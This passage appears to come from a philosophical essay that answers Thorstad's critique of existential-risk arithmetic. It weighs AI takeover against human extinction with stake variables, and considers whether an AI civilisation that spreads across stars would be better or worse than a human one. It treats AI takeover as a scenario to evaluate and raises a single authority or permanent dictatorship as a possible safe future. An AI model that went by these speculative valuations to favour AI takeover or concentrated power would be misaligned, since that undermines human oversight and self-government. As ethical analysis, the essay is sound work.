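In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that common errors in such calculations inflate the value of prevention even further. But he leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for instance by helping a single authority manage every other risk. This possibility is the most important reply for people who work on alignment, because aligned AI might then lower the risk of both takeover and every later catastrophe. Such an authority would also hold an unusual amount of power, so the safest human future could be a permanent dictatorship.

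High later risk doesn't necessarily change how takeover ranks against extinction. If it reduces H from 100 to 5, and M and E are both zero, the stakes of each fall to 5. Preventing either one then matters less compared with reducing poverty today, and so does improving the far future, for the same reason.

But M may not fall with H. An AI civilisation could copy its members and spread them across many stars, which might make it much harder to destroy than a human one. If M stays at −50 while H falls to 5, the stakes are 55 for takeover and 5 for extinction, so AI is by far the more serious risk. If M stays at +50, preventing takeover makes the long-term future worse by 45. Someone who accepts Thorstad's doubts about how long humanity will last therefore has even more reason to care whether an AI civilisation would be good or bad.
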